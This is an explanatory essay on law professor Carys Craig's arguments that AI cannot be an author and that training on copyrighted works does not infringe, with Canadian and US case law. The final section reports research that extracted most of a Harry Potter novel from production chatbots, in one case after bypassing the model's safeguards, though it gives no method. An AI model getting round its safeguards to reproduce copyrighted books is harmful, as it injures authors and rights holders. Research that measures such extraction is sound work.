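# Carys Craig on copyright law, AI authorship and generative AI training

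## Carys Craig and the copyright rules at issue

Carys Craig is a professor at Osgoode Hall Law School, York University, in Toronto, who writes about copyright, technology and the public interest. She has law degrees from Edinburgh, Queen's University and the University of Toronto, and joined Osgoode in 2002. According to IP Osgoode's *Director* page, she has headed IP Osgoode, the school's programme in intellectual property law and technology, since January 2023, and was associate dean for research from 2014 to 2017 and again from 2023 to 2025. Her 2011 book, *Copyright, Communication & Culture*, argued for a "relational" theory of copyright, which she later applied to generative AI.

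She began working on AI with Ian Kerr, a scholar of law and technology at the University of Ottawa. In *The Death of the AI Author* (2021), they argued that the idea of a machine author is a category mistake, however sophisticated the machine. That year she also published *AI and Copyright*, a chapter on the Canadian position, and joined Amani and twelve other scholars in a submission to a federal consultation. In *The AI-Copyright Challenge* (2022), she extended her argument from the things AI systems produce to the works developers train them on. She responded to a further federal consultation, on generative AI, in a submission that appeared in June 2024. In *The AI-Copyright Trap* (2025), written in the summer of 2024, she argues against using copyright to restrain the technology. She returns to the doctrine of originality in her latest article, *Data is Nothing Like Oil*, published in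 March 2026. She also gave evidence to the House of Commons industry committee that month.

In these texts, Craig argues that an AI system cannot be an author, so nobody owns what it generates and anyone may use it. She also argues that training a model on copyrighted works does not infringe their copyright, and that expanding copyright to control AI would harm the creators it is meant to help, a mistake she calls the copyright trap. She combines the first two claims when she writes that copyright should "neither incentivize and reward the use of generative AI nor obstruct its training". A company that sells AI-generated content might welcome the second half of that sentence and dislike the first, while a publisher might feel the reverse. Craig observes that her view of training has grown more controversial, often among critics of AI whose politics are otherwise close to her own.

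### What copyright gives, and to whom

Suppose a writer in Halifax finishes a novel. She has copyright in it once it is fixed on paper or on a disk, and she need not register it. Under section 3 of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), only she may reproduce the novel or any substantial part of it "in any material form whatever", publish it, translate it, turn it into a play, record it as an audiobook, film it or send it to the public over the internet. She may also authorise other people to do these things, which is how most writers earn money from copyright.

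Canadian copyright exists only by statute, so a court cannot add to the rights that Parliament granted. The copyright owner has no exclusive right over reading a novel, discussing it or lending it to a neighbour. The owner controls the first sale of each printed copy, but a reader who has bought the paperback may resell it. Craig points out that authors also have no general right to "adequate" payment for the use of their works. They have a limited set of exclusive rights, which they can trade for whatever the market will pay.

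The author of a work and the owner of its copyright are often different people. The Halifax novelist begins as both. If she assigns the copyright to her publisher, the publisher becomes the owner and can sue a pirate, but she remains the author. Unless she waives them, she also keeps her moral rights, which are broadly the right to have her name on the book and to object to changes that damage her reputation. The copyright still ends seventy years after her death, whoever owns it. If she had written the text as part of her job, her employer would ordinarily have owned the copyright from the start. American law also treats the employer as the *author* of a "work made for hire". National Magazine's *Creativity in the age of AI* contrasts this with Canadian law, which has no such corporate author.

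Under this distinction, someone has to establish that an AI output has an author at all before asking who owns it.

### Originality: skill and judgment

Copyright covers only original works, but the Canadian Parliament never defined "original". The Supreme Court of Canada defined it in *CCH Canadian Ltd v Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). The Law Society, which regulates Ontario's lawyers, ran a library in Toronto whose staff photocopied legal materials for lawyers on request. Three legal publishers sued over eleven works. Some were textbooks or parts of textbooks, but others were much less substantial, such as an index of tax cases and headnotes, the short summaries that a publisher prints above a judgment. The judges had to decide whether works like these were original before they could decide whether the library had infringed copyright.

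Canadian courts had disagreed about the standard for originality. Some judges thought the labour of producing a compilation was enough to earn ownership of it, an approach called "sweat of the brow". Others required creativity, as the United States Supreme Court had in *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory. Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for a unanimous court, chose a position in between. An original work must originate from an author, must not be a copy of another work, and must result from an exercise of "skill and judgment". She defined skill as the use of one's knowledge, developed aptitude or practised ability, and judgment as the capacity to discern and evaluate by comparing different possible ways of producing the work. The exercise must involve intellectual effort and must not be so trivial that it could be called purely mechanical.

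The headnotes met the threshold because their writers had to choose the important parts of a judgment and decide how to arrange them. The judges' reasons, taken without the headnotes, did not qualify as the publishers' works because the publishers had only added details such as dates and the names of counsel, and corrected minor spelling and grammar errors. The Halifax novel easily meets the threshold. A person who only reset it in another typeface would gain no copyright in the result, and the court gave changing a font as an example of a change too trivial to count.

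McLachlin chose this standard partly because she thought that protecting mere labour would favour authors at the expense of the free material from which others make new works. One of the two scholars she cited on this point was Craig, whose 2002 article had warned against a Lockean approach to copyright, which treats a work as the natural property of whoever laboured on it. Craig was therefore resisting the idea that effort or value must always lead to ownership long before she wrote about AI, and her view has some standing in Canadian law.

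### What stays free: ideas, facts and styles

The originality test determines which works copyright protects. A separate rule limits the protection of each work to its expression of ideas, excluding the ideas themselves. In *CCH*, the Supreme Court of Canada relied on a judge's statement in a 1950 case: "The ideas are public property, the literary work is his own."

Another novelist may therefore write about sisters who inherit a ferry. A historian may use what the Halifax writer discovered about a real shipwreck, even if she spent four years in the archives finding it, because copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas. An admirer may imitate her dry, present-tense style. Courts rule on style less often than on facts, but it is free to use for the same reason. *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision Not Panic*, published by Tech Policy Press, groups style with genre and summary among the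 building blocks of creative work that long-standing rules preserve.

Copyright protects more than a work's exact wording, however. A French translation of the novel would share almost no words with the original, and a film might use none of its sentences, yet both need the owner's permission. Protected expression can include a detailed sequence of scenes, but not the bare premise. Judges draw the line case by case, by asking whether the defendant took a "substantial part" of the work. Much of the dispute about AI training concerns this line, since both sides agree that nobody owns the patterns of English prose but disagree about what else a developer takes along with them.

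Everything on the free side belongs to the public domain in the wide sense that Craig uses. The ferry novel's premise, facts and style are in the public domain from the day it goes on sale, and the rest of the novel will join them seventy years after its author's death. People often use the term only for old books whose copyright has run out. Craig's sense also covers anything that never qualified for copyright, which would include the output of an AI system in Craig's view. Craig includes data too, on the ground that it consists of facts and information.

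### Fair dealing, fair use and users' rights

Even protected expression can sometimes be used without permission. In Canada the main rule allowing this is fair dealing, which has two requirements. The use must be for a purpose that Parliament has listed (research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review or news reporting), and it must be fair. In an interview with the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), Craig listed the factors that determine fairness: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, whether there were alternatives, and the effect on the work and its market. A reviewer who quotes three paragraphs of the ferry novel is safe. A website that posts the whole book under the heading "for research" might meet the first requirement but would almost certainly fail the second.

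The Law Society won on this ground because the court found it fair for the society's staff to supply single copies of legal materials for research. The judgment is also remembered for McLachlin's statement that exceptions such as fair dealing are "perhaps more properly understood as users' rights". The wording matters because judges tend to read exceptions narrowly and rights generously. Courts have since largely dropped the "perhaps". In 2021, in a dispute between York University and Access Copyright, which collects licence fees for publishers and writers, the court declined to rule on whether York's copying was fair, but it criticised the lower courts' approach to the question. CIPPIC, an internet-policy law clinic at the University of Ottawa, highlighted a passage in which the judges called public access to works "a primary goal of copyright".

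Fair use is the American counterpart. It has no closed list of purposes, so a court can go straight to whether the use was fair, weighing its purpose and character, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. On paper, this leaves more room for uses that legislators did not foresee. Craig describes the Canadian doctrine as "somewhat more restrictive", but she told CAUT that two decades of generous rulings by the Supreme Court of Canada have made the difference less and less significant. An American ruling on AI training is still at most persuasive in a Canadian court, and the Supreme Court warned in *CCH* that American copyright cases may not transfer easily.

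### How developers train a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, music or code in response to a request. To build one that writes, developers first collect an enormous amount of text, much of it with software that visits websites and copies what it finds. If the ferry novel is online, lawfully or otherwise, a copy may end up in the collection. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training it receives a series of tokens from the novel, say "the sisters sold the", and calculates how probable each possible next token is. The training program compares the result with the actual next token, perhaps "ferry", and adjusts the weights to make "ferry" slightly more probable next time. After billions of passages,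 the weights capture detailed statistical patterns in language. Developers usually then train the model further on chosen examples and human ratings to make its answers more useful. The finished model consists of weights and contains no folder of books, and Craig describes the process as turning a work's meaning "into math". Yet models can also retain passages in a way that lets a user later extract the original wording, which is called memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, found that litigants, courts and scholars disagreed about what memorisation is, whether it is happening and what it means for copyright.

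### Inputs and outputs

This process raises two legal questions, one about inputs and one about outputs. The first is whether the developer needed permission from the novelist, or whoever now owns her copyright, to copy the ferry novel for training. The answer may depend on any of the rules above: whether the copying falls within the owner's exclusive rights, whether the developer took expression or only facts and patterns, and whether the dealing was fair. It may also depend on where the copy came from. According to Tech Policy Press, an American judge in a case against the AI company Anthropic found that training on copyrighted books was fair use but still held the company to account for obtaining millions of books from pirate sources.

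The other question is who, if anyone, owns a model's output. If a customer asks the finished model for a novel about a family and a boat and gets three hundred pages back, they might belong to the customer, the developer or nobody. The answer depends on the rules on authorship and originality, and need not involve the novelist's rights. Her rights matter if the new text follows her book too closely, but that is a complaint of infringement, which can succeed whether or not anyone owns the new text. In *AI and copyright law*, a York University profile of her work, Craig agrees that outputs that closely mimic existing works should count as infringing.

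A legislature can decide whether AI training requires a licence separately from whether AI outputs receive copyright. It could require licences and grant copyright, or do neither. The United Kingdom and South Africa, for example, have enacted provisions for works made without a human author, but those provisions do not determine whether a developer may train on other people's books. Craig argues that training should not require a licence and that outputs should not receive copyright. She bases both positions on the premise that authorship is an act of communication between people.

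## Why Craig holds that an AI cannot be an author

Craig and Kerr (2019) brought a draft of *Death of the AI Author* to We Robot, a conference on law and robotics, when many scholars were asking whether software had become sophisticated enough to count as an author. They argued that this sophistication was irrelevant. They took their title from "The Death of the Author", a 1967 essay in which the French critic Roland Barthes argued that readers should stop treating a writer's intentions as the source of a text's meaning. Barthes was attacking what scholars call the romantic author, the solitary genius who makes something out of nothing.

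### The romantic author and the machine

Craig starts from the claim that the solitary genius is a myth. The Halifax novelist learned her language from other people, took her plot devices from other novels and found her shipwreck in an archive. In the Canadian Bar Association podcast interview *Carys Craig on generative AI and the dangers of the copyright trap*, Craig said that human authors have always recombined existing material, and that the law has always recognised this as authorship.

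Craig and Kerr argue that people who call a machine an author rely on the myth of the romantic author. These people imagine the system as an independent mind that produces a work by itself, and overlook the programmers, the user and the many writers whose texts were used to train it. Craig and Kerr conclude that anyone who rejects the romantic author must also reject the AI author.

The critique of romantic authorship does not by itself show that an AI cannot be an author. Annemarie Bridy, an American law professor, also drew on it in *Coding Creativity* (2012), but she held that "all creativity is inherently algorithmic" (quoted in Randall's summary of the paper) and inferred that the law should not see computer-made works as very different from human ones. Craig agrees with Bridy that humans recombine, so she needs another reason to treat human recombination as authorship but not a machine's,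 and she finds it in communication.

### What an author does and what an author is

Copyright lawyers usually ask what an author must *do*. In Canada the answer is to exercise skill and judgment, and a machine could conceivably pass such a test one day. Craig and Kerr want to ask first what an author must *be*. They answer that an author is someone who takes part in social life and addresses other people. A novelist responds to books she has read and expects readers to respond to hers, and in doing so she develops her relations with others and her sense of herself. They write that "human communication is the very point of authorship as a social practice", a passage Gervais (2019) quotes with approval in *Can Machines be Authors?*. They deny that this is a prejudice in favour of things made by humans, because they think the practice would have no point without a human author and a human audience.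 A diary that nobody else reads can still qualify, since they count developing a sense of self as part of the purpose of authorship.

Craig had been working on this theory for years before she and Kerr applied it to AI. In *Reconstructing the Author-Self* (2007), she drew on feminist theory to rethink the person copyright law calls an author, and her 2011 book has a chapter on authorship and conceptions of the self. In this earlier work she was criticising how the law treats human authors. She thought it cast them as isolated owners and so failed to recognise how social their creativity is.

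The term "category mistake" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a visitor touring the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asking to see the university. The visitor has misunderstood what kind of thing a university is. Craig and Kerr think that looking for an author inside a language model is the same kind of mistake. A model calculates probable sequences of tokens, and on their account it has nothing to communicate. In the 2019 draft, they insisted that the mistake does not concern the "current or potential capacities" of machines, so improving a model would not make it an author.

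Craig describes AI outputs as "de facto unauthored", and therefore outside copyright unless a legislature creates a fiction to bring them in. The British statute creates such a fiction when it treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. Craig doesn't deny that a parliament has this power, but she thinks using it would be a mistake.

Craig bases this view on the purpose of copyright, which is to encourage people to create and share works. Software needs no encouragement, and AI tools have already cut the cost of producing a picture or a song to almost nothing. Craig also fears that protecting AI output would discourage human creativity. A company could generate millions of melodies, claim them all, and leave songwriters unsure which tunes were safe to use. The danger is smaller than it sounds, because a songwriter doesn't infringe by independently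 writing a tune she has never heard, though she may have to prove that in court. Craig also says in the Canadian Bar Association interview that Hollywood studios wanting copyright in their scripts will have to keep employing human writers.

In *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, Elmahjub (2025) argues that none of the traditional justifications for copyright (incentives, reward for labour, protection of the author's personality) applies to generative output. This argument leads to the same result as Craig's without relying on her theory, so a reader who doubts that authorship is essentially dialogue can still agree with her about who should own an AI-generated picture.

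### One prompt, six hundred prompts and a revised novel

If someone types "a ferry at sunset, in oils" and keeps the first image that appears, Craig holds that the image has no author and anyone may copy it. The user contributed an idea, and the machine determined how the image looked.

It is less clear that relational authorship alone produces this answer. A user who sends the picture to a friend as a birthday card is communicating with another person, but so is someone who sends a card from a shop, and sending that card doesn't make them its author. The older distinction between ideas and expression is what rules out the user's claim. That distinction may become harder to maintain, since Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, expects creativity to lie increasingly in asking the right questions.

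Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, is a much harder case. Allen put more than 600 prompts into the image generator Midjourney and then edited the result with other software. The US Copyright Office refused to register the image because he would not disclaim the parts Midjourney had generated. Craig's remarks suggest a more generous view. She told the Canadian Bar Association that a user who adds prompts, chooses between results and keeps tinkering is doing what we would "typically recognize as being creativity anyway", and that the threshold for originality is very low. But she acknowledged an unresolved debate about control. A user cannot predict what a prompt will produce, which leaves a gap between what the user meant to express and the resulting image.

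She does not settle how much control closes that gap. The number of prompts cannot be the measure, since a person could enter 600 of them at random. It is also unclear how to apply her rule that users own only the elements that come from their own skill and judgment. Allen's retouching is easy to identify, but his prompts affected the whole image without determining any particular part of it. In her Ottawa doctoral thesis, *Following Generative AI Down the Rabbit Hole*, Mizrahi (2024) approaches the problem with a similar theory. She asks whether a collaboration between a person and a machine furthers the dialogue that copyright exists to promote, and treats the person's creative autonomy as the governing principle. Asking this is better than counting prompts, but a judge would still have to decide how much autonomy is enough.

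Suppose the Halifax novelist writes her book herself and uses a chatbot to revise it. She is plainly its author, and anyone who pirates the whole novel infringes her copyright. If she let the chatbot rewrite chapter nine and accepted the new version unread, Craig's rule implies that anyone may use the chatbot's wording in that chapter, though the plot and characters she had developed may still be protected. Most revision falls between these two cases. A writer rejects two suggested sentences, accepts a third and changes its verb, and a year later she probably can't remember which words were hers.

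Craig's generous standard for human authorship also weakens her point about Hollywood. If a little selecting and reworking makes someone an author, a studio that once employed six writers could employ one to revise a model's drafts and still secure copyright in much of the script.

### Neutrality, personhood and unowned code

Ryan Abbott, a law professor who represented the inventor Stephen Thaler in the leading American case, thinks the law should protect AI-generated works. He argues for what he calls AI legal neutrality. According to The Breaker's *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality*, he believes legal outcomes should depend on behaviour, not on whether the actor is a human or a machine. On this view, if copyright would protect a picture painted by a person, it should also protect an identical picture made by a machine.

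Craig also believes in neutrality, and she set out her version in a handbook that Abbott edited. She wants to keep the purpose of the law constant. If copyright exists to encourage people to communicate, then protecting a machine's picture in the same way as a person's abandons the reason for protecting either. Abbott can answer that the public benefits from good pictures wherever they come from. They therefore disagree about what copyright is for, and the category-mistake argument cannot settle that disagreement, because Craig's answer is one of its premises.

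Others object that authorship need not involve a person. Moruzzi's *Big Tech is wrong* reports computer scientist Advait Sarkar's view that past cultures did not always require an author to be a person, so the concept can change again. This is awkward for Craig because she too regards authorship as a social practice, and societies change their practices. Her best reply is that a society which credited machines as authors would no longer be using the word for the activity it used to describe. That is a persuasive reason not to make the change, but it doesn't show that the change is impossible.

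Chatbots make the difficulty more pressing because they now hold conversations for hours, answer objections and revise their positions, and some research papers name a model as author. If authorship is dialogue, chatbots may already be taking part in it. In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue that ChatGPT is not an author because it cannot assert or promise anything, has no beliefs or intentions and cannot take responsibility for its text. But this argument depends on what a system can do, and a later system might do more. Gervais would similarly withhold copyright "until and unless" the machine, or a human proxy, can accept full responsibility for the text, for example if it is libellous.

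Craig and Kerr make a stronger claim, that no improvement would make an AI an author, so they need a reason that holds however much AI improves. David Fewer, general counsel of the Ottawa clinic CIPPIC, says bluntly in a slide talk that an AI cannot be an author "because it is not alive". That would be decisive, but it rests on biology rather than dialogue, and a sceptic will ask why biology matters to authorship. Uebel and Hamamra (2026), who also call AI authorship a category mistake, give a better reason in *Authorship After Generative AI*, which is that statistical systems cannot occupy positions of accountability, vulnerability and "justificatory dialogue". When a paper credited to a model turns out to be wrong, the people who released the paper have to answer for it and decide whether to withdraw it. Naming the model as author, or having a long conversation with it, does not change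 that. A legislature might change it by giving AI systems legal duties and something to lose. The category-mistake argument is therefore strong for present systems, but Craig and Kerr have not shown that it holds for every possible one.

Software raises a more immediate problem. AI now writes much of the world's new code, and on Craig's view nobody owns that code unless a programmer has contributed enough skill and judgment. A company can still keep its source code secret and bind its customers by contract, though a contract binds only those who agree to it. Open-source projects have less protection without copyright. Some of their licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code, and programmers can enforce that condition because they own the copyright. Craig would reply that a thing's value doesn't justify owning it, and Gervais calls the assumption that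 it does a "normative error". That is a good answer to a company that would have produced the code anyway, but it does little to help a volunteer project that uses copyright to keep its work open.

Craig's position is also difficult to enforce. She accepts that AI outputs can look the same as human work, so a person who conceals a machine's role may obtain rights that an honest applicant would lose. She suggests rules like those of trademark law, so that buyers know whether a human made what they are buying, but these too depend on sellers telling the truth. Even so, she maintains that copyright is "perfectly capable" of absorbing AI. Fewer (2025), in *Copyright Update*, is more doubtful. He agrees that the test is human skill and judgment but argues that machine activity raises different regulatory questions, and that some outputs may merit protection outside copyright against misappropriation.

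### Thaler v Perlmutter

American courts have now ruled on the simplest case, in which no human claims to be the author. Thaler built a system he named the Creativity Machine and applied to register an image, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he described the image as "Created autonomously by machine", listed the machine as sole author and claimed only to own the copyright. The Copyright Office refused. On 18 March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being".

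The judges reached this result by reading the statute, without needing a theory of authorship. Congress had measured the term of copyright by the author's life, provided for the author's surviving family and required a signature to transfer ownership, and none of this makes sense for a machine. Fewer thinks that the argument from the author's lifespan "misses the point", and Craig's objection is likewise more fundamental. If Congress rewrote those provisions, the court's reasoning would no longer hold, but Craig would still regard a machine author as a fiction.

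Thaler asked the Supreme Court to decide whether AI output can be copyrighted without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (quoted in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*). *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment. The refusal leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place but does not endorse it. That ruling does not help decide whether Allen's image can be copyrighted, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human made his image, and the judges declined to consider his later argument that he was its author.

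### CIPPIC v Sahni

Canada's test case is less clear-cut. Ankit Sahni gave an app called RAGHAV his photograph of a sunset, van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a number setting how strongly to apply the painting's style. In December 2021 the Canadian Intellectual Property Office registered the resulting image, *SURYAST*, with Sahni and the app as co-authors, through an automated system that issues certificates instantly without checking anything. The American office refused to register the image, and India's registered it but later issued a notice of withdrawal. In July 2024 CIPPIC asked the Federal Court to strike out or correct the Canadian registration.

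CIPPIC argues that the *Copyright Act* presupposes a human author, that Sahni supplied only an idea, and that choosing three inputs is too trivial to count as skill and judgment. In the policy section of its written argument, it adds that copyright protects human expression and not machine output, which is the point closest to Craig's view. Sahni replies that he exercised skill and judgment in taking the photograph, and that the app made a distinct contribution. He adds that the Act already recognises non-human "makers" of films, so authorship cannot be strictly limited to natural persons.

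Under Craig's approach, the app cannot be an author, but Sahni's claim does not fail entirely. He took the photograph, and if its composition survives in *SURYAST*, he may have rights in that composition, though not in the brushstrokes. Music Publishers Canada, which the court allowed to intervene in June 2026, similarly argued in submissions filed on 15 July that only a human can be an author and that judges should assess the human's contribution case by case.

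The court had not yet heard the case at that point, and it may never decide the question of authorship. CIPPIC has no rights in the image, so it must first persuade the judge that it has standing to sue, either as an "interested person" under the Act or on public interest grounds. Sahni takes no position on standing. If the judge decides that CIPPIC lacks it, the certificate naming an app as co-author will stay on the register.

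## Why Craig holds that training on copyrighted works does not infringe

On Craig's theory of authorship, a novelist addresses other people, so only people can be her audience. In *The AI-Copyright Challenge*, Craig drew on this idea to argue that developers do not infringe copyright by training models on protected works. She restated this argument in *The AI-Copyright Trap*, maintaining that training does not engage the owner's rights at all. Even if it did, she argued, it would usually be fair dealing in Canada or fair use in the United States, neither of which requires the owner's consent.

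### A machine is no audience

Craig argues that a model is as incapable of "receiving, reading, or enjoying" a work as it is of writing one. A person can read the ferry novel as something its author wanted to tell her, but a model cannot. A developer who trains a model on the novel therefore isn't using the novel as a work, meaning as expression addressed to people. The developer obtains statistics about which words tend to follow which, and these are information, which copyright does not protect.

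Other scholars have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. In *Remarks on Technological Neutrality in Copyright Law as a Subject Matter Problem*, Drassinower starts from the rule that copyright protects only original expression and infers that a merely technical use of a work creates no liability.

The American law professor Robert Brauneis thinks these arguments depend on an ambiguity in the word "expression". In *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024), he names Craig among their proponents and finds three meanings of the word in their work. If expression means the language of a novel, training plainly uses it. If it means protected material that reappears in a new work, training seldom uses it, but neither does a human novelist's reading, and she still pays, directly or indirectly, for most of the books she learns from. Training differs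 from human learning only if expression means the feelings a work produces in its reader. Brauneis accepts that difference but would give it no legal weight, because copyright protects books for their educational value as well as for the pleasure of reading them.

Craig can answer part of this. A student or a library pays for a copy of a book, and nobody then charges the student for learning from it. The comparison supports making developers buy their books, but it is a much weaker reason to make them buy a further licence for training. The rest is harder to answer. A developer wants well-written novels because its customers want well-written text, and the people who read the software's output are an audience even though the software is not.

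### Technological neutrality and the SODRAC problem

The reproduction right in Canada's *Copyright Act* does not mention an audience, but Craig reads that limit into it through a principle of technological neutrality. In *Technological Neutrality* (2016), Craig distinguished three ways judges apply copyright to a new technology. Under a "restrictive" approach, they apply the words of the statute to each technical act, so every technical copy counts as a copy in law. Under an "intermediate" approach, they treat technologies with the same function alike. Craig prefers what she then called the "expansive" approach and now calls substantive technological neutrality, under which judges adjust the rights so that copyright keeps the same balance of interests as before.

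A scholar could always read a thousand novels in a library and count by hand how often each writer used the word "sea". She needed no permission because she made no copies. A computer has to copy the novels before it can count the words. If each of those copies requires a licence, novelists gain control over an activity they never controlled, although nobody has changed the statute.

The principle can also be used against Craig. Brauneis argues that the law leaves reading unrestricted partly because human readers have limits that training software exceeds. No scholar could read every novel in print and then write ten thousand more. A judge who wanted to preserve the old balance might decide that novelists now need more protection. Craig conceded in 2016 that true neutrality is unattainable and that each version of the principle can serve particular interests.

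A more immediate obstacle is the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *CBC v SODRAC* (2015). The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation made digital copies of musical works while preparing programmes for licensed broadcasts, and SODRAC, which collects royalties for such copying, wanted payment. Justice Rothstein, writing for the majority, held that these were reproductions like any other. He wrote that technological neutrality "cannot change the express terms of the Copyright Act", though it could affect how much the copies were worth. Justice Abella dissented because she thought a broadcaster should not owe separate royalties for copies it makes only because the technology requires them.

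Craig sides with Abella, but she concedes that the majority "can be taken to have ruled" that every copy that is more than transitory counts, even if it was made for a permitted purpose. A developer might try to distinguish the case because the CBC's copies led to broadcasts that people watched, but Rothstein relied on the wording of the statute, which applies equally to copying a novel for a training set. While *SODRAC* stands, Craig's main argument works better as a proposal for Canadian law than as a description of it. According to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), Craig herself told the committee only that it was "not clear" that training implicates owners' rights.

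### One novel from download to output

Suppose a developer in Toronto downloads the ferry novel. The download engages the reproduction right, and the novelist has a strong claim under *SODRAC*. Craig answers that no human recipient ever enjoys the copy, which is a "merely incidental precursor" to machine learning.

The developer then stores the file for months so that it can train later models. This is another reproduction, and the longer it lasts, the harder it is to call transitory. Craig gives the same answer, which is persuasive if the file stays on a private server but less so if the developer shares it. Craig defends the aims of Books3, a collection of pirated books whose creator wanted to help smaller developers compete with wealthy corporations. But anyone who downloaded Books3 could also have read the books, so distributing it looks like use as a work even under her test.

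Next, software tokenises the novel. Craig says that the tokenised information is not expression that an owner can claim. That seems wrong for the token file, because its numbers keep the novel's order and a simple program can turn them back into the exact words. Her claim that nobody reads the file is the better defence. The *Copyright Act* also has an exception for temporary copies that are essential to a technological process, but only if the copy lasts no longer than the process and serves a non-infringing use.

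Training then adjusts the model's weights. If the weights capture only general patterns of English, they do not reproduce the novel, and Craig's description of meaning turned into mathematics is accurate. But if someone can recover whole pages of the novel from the weights, the model may itself be a reproduction of a substantial part of the novel.

Finally, a customer asks the model for a story. Craig accepts that if the model produces the novel's opening chapter, the developer may have infringed copyright by reproducing it and communicating it to the public. If the model instead produces a new story in the same dry, present-tense style, she says the novelist has no claim.

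### Is training fair dealing?

Given *SODRAC*, a Canadian developer would probably have to rely on Craig's fallback argument, fair dealing. Its first requirement, a listed purpose, is not very demanding. The Supreme Court held in *CCH* that judges must read "research" generously and that it includes research for profit. In *SOCAN v Bell* (2012), the Court counted consumers' listening to short song previews before buying as research. But Access Copyright, the licensing body, argued in its submission to the federal consultation on generative AI that text and data mining engages owners' exclusive rights and falls outside the existing fair dealing exceptions.

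The developer would then have to show that its dealing was fair under the six factors in *CCH*. Craig's position is strongest on the character of the dealing, which concerns what the user does with the copies. Keeping them on a private server is much fairer than distributing them. The factor concerning alternatives to the dealing also favours her. McLachlin asked whether a non-copyrighted equivalent would have served and held that the availability of a licence was irrelevant. A model cannot learn how Canadians write now from books from before 1920. The nature of the work matters little for a published novel, though it would count against a developer whose crawler had found a confidential manuscript.

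The purpose of the dealing is more contested, because *CCH* allows judges to treat commercial research as less fair than charitable research. A university studying Maritime dialect has an easier case than a company selling subscriptions. The amount of the dealing is the entire novel, although McLachlin accepted that a researcher may need a whole article. *Bell* also offers the developer some help. Craig explains that the court refused to add together all the previews that customers had streamed, because that would have put digital services at a disadvantage. By the same reasoning, a judge should consider the dealing with this novel without counting the millions of other books the developer copied.

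The last factor is the effect on the work. McLachlin asked whether the *reproduced* work was likely to compete with the original. Read literally, this test favours Craig, because nobody can buy the copy in the training set. A novelist will reply that the developer copied her book to build a machine that writes novels, and that those novels will compete with hers.

A Canadian court may have to decide between them in *Toronto Star v OpenAI*, which several of the country's largest news publishers began in November 2024. A year later, the Ontario Superior Court of Justice ruled that it had jurisdiction over most of the dispute. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright or dealt fairly with the publishers' articles.

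### The American rulings

American judges have already ruled on whether training is fair use. In *Bartz v Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training the model Claude on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose. He also approved Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. But he refused to excuse the company for downloading more than seven million pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library. The writers who sued did not allege that Claude's outputs to users contained infringing passages.

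Two days later, in *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but he thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases. His main concern was "market dilution", in which a model floods the market with books that compete with an author's work, even if none of them copies it. Alsup had compared this complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria found the comparison inept because no schoolchild could produce competing books on that scale. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution.

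Both judgments support Craig's fallback argument but not her main one, because both judges assumed that training copies needed a justification. Alsup's treatment of the pirated library is also hard to reconcile with the idea of use as a work. If copying for a machine does not engage copyright, it should not matter whether the developer bought the book or pirated it. Craig's principles weigh clearly against the dilution argument, because copyright has never protected a novelist from new books that take only her ideas or style. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* similarly treats the development of new AI as a transformative purpose and leaves judges to assess outputs use by use.

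The case most at odds with Craig's theory concerns a search tool for lawyers. ROSS Intelligence trained the tool with material derived from the headnotes of Westlaw, a competing service. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in a federal trial court in Delaware, held that this was not fair use, and noted that the case involved only non-generative AI. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled against fair use in September 2026, as The Rio Times (November 2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. The appeals court also distinguished the tool from generative AI, so neither ruling settles whether training a chatbot is fair use. On Craig's test, however, ROSS should have had an easier case than a chatbot developer, because its tool directed lawyers to judicial opinions and did not write anything that could replace the headnotes.

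### Do models contain the books?

In *Addressing Opportunities, Risks, and Regulation of AI in Canada's Strategic Industries*, the prepared text of her March 2026 evidence, Craig (2026) wrote that a system in training "does not memorize or reproduce the works it processes". According to the official transcript, she left that sentence out when she spoke. She had only five minutes, so the omission may mean nothing, but the sentence is too broad.

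This position was easier to defend in 2024. Brauneis thought that near-verbatim outputs were already relatively rare and would become rarer, and cited an experiment on image generators that had produced 94 near-copies in 175 million attempts. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that memorisation of text was much more uneven. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* novel so thoroughly that they could generate nearly all of it from its opening words. It had not memorised most of the books they tested, and had retained almost nothing of a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

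Commercial chatbots' safeguards against this do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered about 96% of the same *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. An obscure novel is probably at much less risk than a famous book that is widely quoted online.

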